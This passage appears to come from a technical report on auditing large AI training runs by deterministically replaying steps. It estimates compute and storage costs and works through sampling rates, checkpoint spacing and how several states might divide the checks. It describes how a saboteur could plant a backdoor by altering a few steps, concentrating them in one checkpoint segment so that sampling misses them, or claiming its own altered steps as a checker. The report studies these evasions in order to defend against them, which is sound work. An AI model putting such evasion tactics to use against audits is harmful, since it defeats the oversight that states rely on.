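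The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. They were measured on different chips against different baselines, the methods provide different guarantees, and TBIK's figure is for inference, not training. Reported figures vary widely even among batch-invariant kernels. Zhang and colleagues measured an overhead of 10–33%, Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20%, and Rhyner and colleagues list running times 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. Some of the overhead should fall with more engineering. Zhang and colleagues call their matrix kernel, which reached 63% of cuBLAS's speed on large inputs, a demonstration and say they have not fully optimized it.

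*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the best evidence that determinism can have low overhead at large scale. Its matrix kernels match or beat the speed of the usual split-K versions in most major cases. But its guarantee of identical results covers only repeated runs and changes in a token's position within a batch, so it doesn't help a state with another maker's chips. Nobody has published the overhead of bitwise agreement across makers for a run on thousands of chips.

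A state that accepts a similar model avoids the slowdown that comes from requiring identical bits. When Amirkhanyan and colleagues repeated the training of Olmo 3 7B on TPUs, they reached up to 57.4% of the chips' peak speed.

### What it costs to replay one step

Donaghy and colleagues report no audit times, but their measurements allow an estimate. One server with eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,300 per chip. A typical Open-1B step has 4,718,592 tokens, so one H100 needs

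4,718,592 / 5,262 ≈ 900 seconds

or 15 minutes. Steps near the end of the run have twice as many tokens and take half an hour.

At this speed, one H100 would need almost two and a half years to replay the whole run. But a replay is easier to spread across many chips than the original run, in which every step had to wait for the one before it. The checker already has a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so about 810 H100s could each replay one segment at the same time. Most would finish in about 25 hours, and those with the larger steps in about 50.

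DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives an idea of the cost for a much larger model. It has 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The largest steps therefore need

6 × 49 billion × 94.4 million ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

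not counting part of the attention calculation. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the replay uses 40% of that, as PyTorch did on a single server in Gensyn's tests, one step takes 19 hours of H100 time. Spread over 768 chips, the number in NVIDIA's default set-up for Nemotron 3 Ultra, it would take about 90 seconds.

The table compares the two models. The storage figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are based on the assumption that its weights are kept in BF16 and its optimizer averages in FP32, as in Open-1B. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main optimizer, Muon, keeps one average per weight instead of two.

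| | Open-1B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 80,957 | At least 350,000 |
| H100 time for one large step | 15 to 30 minutes | 19 hours |
| H100 time for the whole run | 880 days | 280,000 days |
| One saved training state | 16 GB | 9.6 TB |
| Checkpoints every 100 steps | 13 TB | 34,000 TB |
| A saved state for every step | 1,300 TB | 3.4 million TB |

If JUPITER's 24,000 GPUs performed like H100s, they could in theory repeat the whole DeepSeek-V4-Pro run in about 12 days. With kernels as slow as Open-1B's, it would take about 80 days. Both figures are optimistic because mixture-of-experts models need a lot of communication between chips. The strongest closed models have probably used more computing than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so their runs would take longer to repeat.

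Memory sets a minimum size for the checker's cluster. The weights, optimizer averages and FP32 gradients of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up about 16 TB. Holding them requires at least 56 MI350Xs, with 288 GB of memory each, or 87 GB200s, with 186 GB each, and activations need additional memory. A smaller cluster could keep idle parts on disk, as Open-1B's audit software does, but would spend more time moving data. Public computing centres can train models of this size, though. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion weights on shared public machines in the EU.

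A single checkpoint of 9.6 TB is easy to move. NVIDIA gives each GPU in its GB300 clusters a network connection of 800 gigabits per second, which could carry the checkpoint in about a minute and a half. A line of 100 gigabits per second between two countries would take 13 minutes. Sending all 3,500 checkpoints over that line would take a month, so a country that wants them all should receive them during training or collect them on physical drives.

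Replaying a very large run may also require extra records for each step. When the loss spiked, DeepSeek's engineers temporarily chose each token's experts using weights from several steps earlier. To replay one of those steps, a checker needs either the older weights or the stored choices, as well as the usual training state. The engineers also rounded some gradients up or down at random before exchanging them, so a checker has to reproduce the random numbers used for the rounding.

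### What emulation on ordinary processors costs

Cankaya estimates how many server processors it would take to check inference without GPUs. In one example, a checker samples 3,200 requests of about 6,000 tokens each from a model with 100 billion active weights. Repeating them within a day would take about three large processors running at 60% of peak speed, if they did ordinary arithmetic. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, Cankaya's estimate is about 275 processors, but this assumes peak speed. At 60%, it would be about 460. Cankaya expects emulation to multiply these numbers by at least ten.

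Under the same assumptions, one processor would need about 8 hours for a step of a model the size of Open-1B, and 200 processors would need a day for one large DeepSeek-V4-Pro step.

The factor of ten looks optimistic, however. The Hawkeye simulator's times on an Apple M4 Pro work out to about 3 billion operations per second. A step of Open-1B's size would take roughly six months at that speed. Cankaya's assumptions imply a speed about 500 times higher. A large server processor is much faster than an M4 Pro, but probably not 500 times faster.

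For now, emulation is practical for individual matrix products, such as the one operation left at the end of a dispute. A member state that wants to emulate thousands of full training steps needs a simulator that runs on GPUs, and would have to pay someone to write it.

### How many steps are enough

A state that can't afford to replay everything can choose steps at random. Suppose a run has N steps, somebody altered a of them, and the state replays n. If each step has a recorded starting state and any alteration causes a mismatch, the chance of catching at least one altered step is approximately

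1 − (1 − n/N)ᵃ

For a run of 100,000 steps:

| Altered steps | Chance of catching one by replaying 1% of the run | Share to replay for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Sampling works well against widespread cheating and badly against a few careful changes. Cankaya's favourable numbers apply to an operator who misreports a fixed share of a large volume of inference. If p is the share of false records and k the number of samples, the chance of catching one is

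1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, whether the operator has a million records or a trillion. At a fixed rate, the number of false records grows in proportion to the workload.

A saboteur may be able to plant a backdoor by altering ten steps, however long the run is. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the checker has to replay 26% of the run. That is 26,000 steps out of 100,000, or about 91,000 of the 350,000 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's run. To replay that share during training, the state would need roughly a quarter of the original cluster's computing power.

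If the poisoned documents all fit into one batch, replaying half the run leaves a 50% chance of missing them. Later training might weaken a backdoor planted in a single step, but a member state shouldn't rely on that. If it suspects that a handful of documents were poisoned, it should plan to replay the whole run.

The slowdown then counts twice, because the replay uses the same slow arithmetic. If training takes s times as long as usual and the state replays a share f of the steps on similar chips, the total cost in ordinary training runs is

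s × (1 + f)

With f = 1, this comes to about 2 runs for a deterministic mode on an identical cluster, 2.2 to 3.2 runs for CertiSum compared with ordinary MXFP4, and 10 to 14 runs for Open-1B's software.

### Why the spacing of checkpoints matters

The sampling formula assumes that the checker can start from any step. If checkpoints are saved only every 100 steps, checking a randomly chosen step takes about 50 steps of replay on average, most of them just to reach that step. It makes more sense to replay the whole segment between two checkpoints and compare the hash after every step.

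But sampling whole segments helps a saboteur who knows where the checkpoints are. With 100,000 steps there are 1,000 segments. If the saboteur puts all ten changes into one segment, replaying 1% of the segments has a 1% chance of finding them instead of 10%. A 95% chance of finding them then requires replaying 95% of the run.

Saving every training state would solve this. That is expensive but possible for a model like Open-1B, which would need 1,300 TB, but it isn't feasible for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which would need 3.4 million TB. A cheaper solution is for the host to recreate the training state just before each chosen step, starting from the nearest checkpoint. The member state compares the recreated state's hash with the one the host recorded during training, so the host can't substitute another state, and then replays the single step on its own machines. This requires a deterministic original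 run, an original cluster that still works, and a hash for every step. At Gensyn's hashing speed per GPU, hashing would add about 40 seconds to each 90-second step of a run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on 768 GPUs, so a large project would have to move the hashing onto the GPUs first.

### Dividing the steps among several states

The members of a joint project could split the steps among themselves, as Gensyn hopes volunteers will do for Open-1B. If seven states split the Open-1B steps evenly, each would replay about 11,600, which would take about 16 days on one server with eight H100s.

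Each state would then rely on the other six for most of the evidence. If one of the seven is the saboteur, it could volunteer for the steps it altered and report that they match. The members should therefore assign steps by a random draw that no single member controls, after the host has handed over all its hashes. A single altered step still has a one in seven chance of going to the saboteur. With ten altered steps assigned independently, the chance that the saboteur gets all of them is less than one in 100 million.

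Having two member states check each step removes the risk from a single dishonest member but doubles the work. Each step needs one more checker than the number of members who might collude, so if two might be working together, it needs three.

Lazy checking is harder to rule out than sabotage. Gensyn publishes the expected hashes, so anyone can report a match without replaying the step. If the step was computed honestly, checking it again won't expose this, because the lazy report is correct. One remedy is for the host to give its hashes to a neutral body instead of publishing them, and for each state to submit its own hash before seeing the host's. The neutral body must also keep the states from sharing answers, because whoever replays the next step starts from the checkpoint that the previous step should produce, and so has the answer for that previous step.

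A dishonest member could also report a mismatch that doesn't exist. If the run uses portable arithmetic, any other member can check the report by repeating the step. With ordinary arithmetic, only members with matching chips or a working emulator could do so. Those members would also have to do the whole audit, and the others would have to trust their results.
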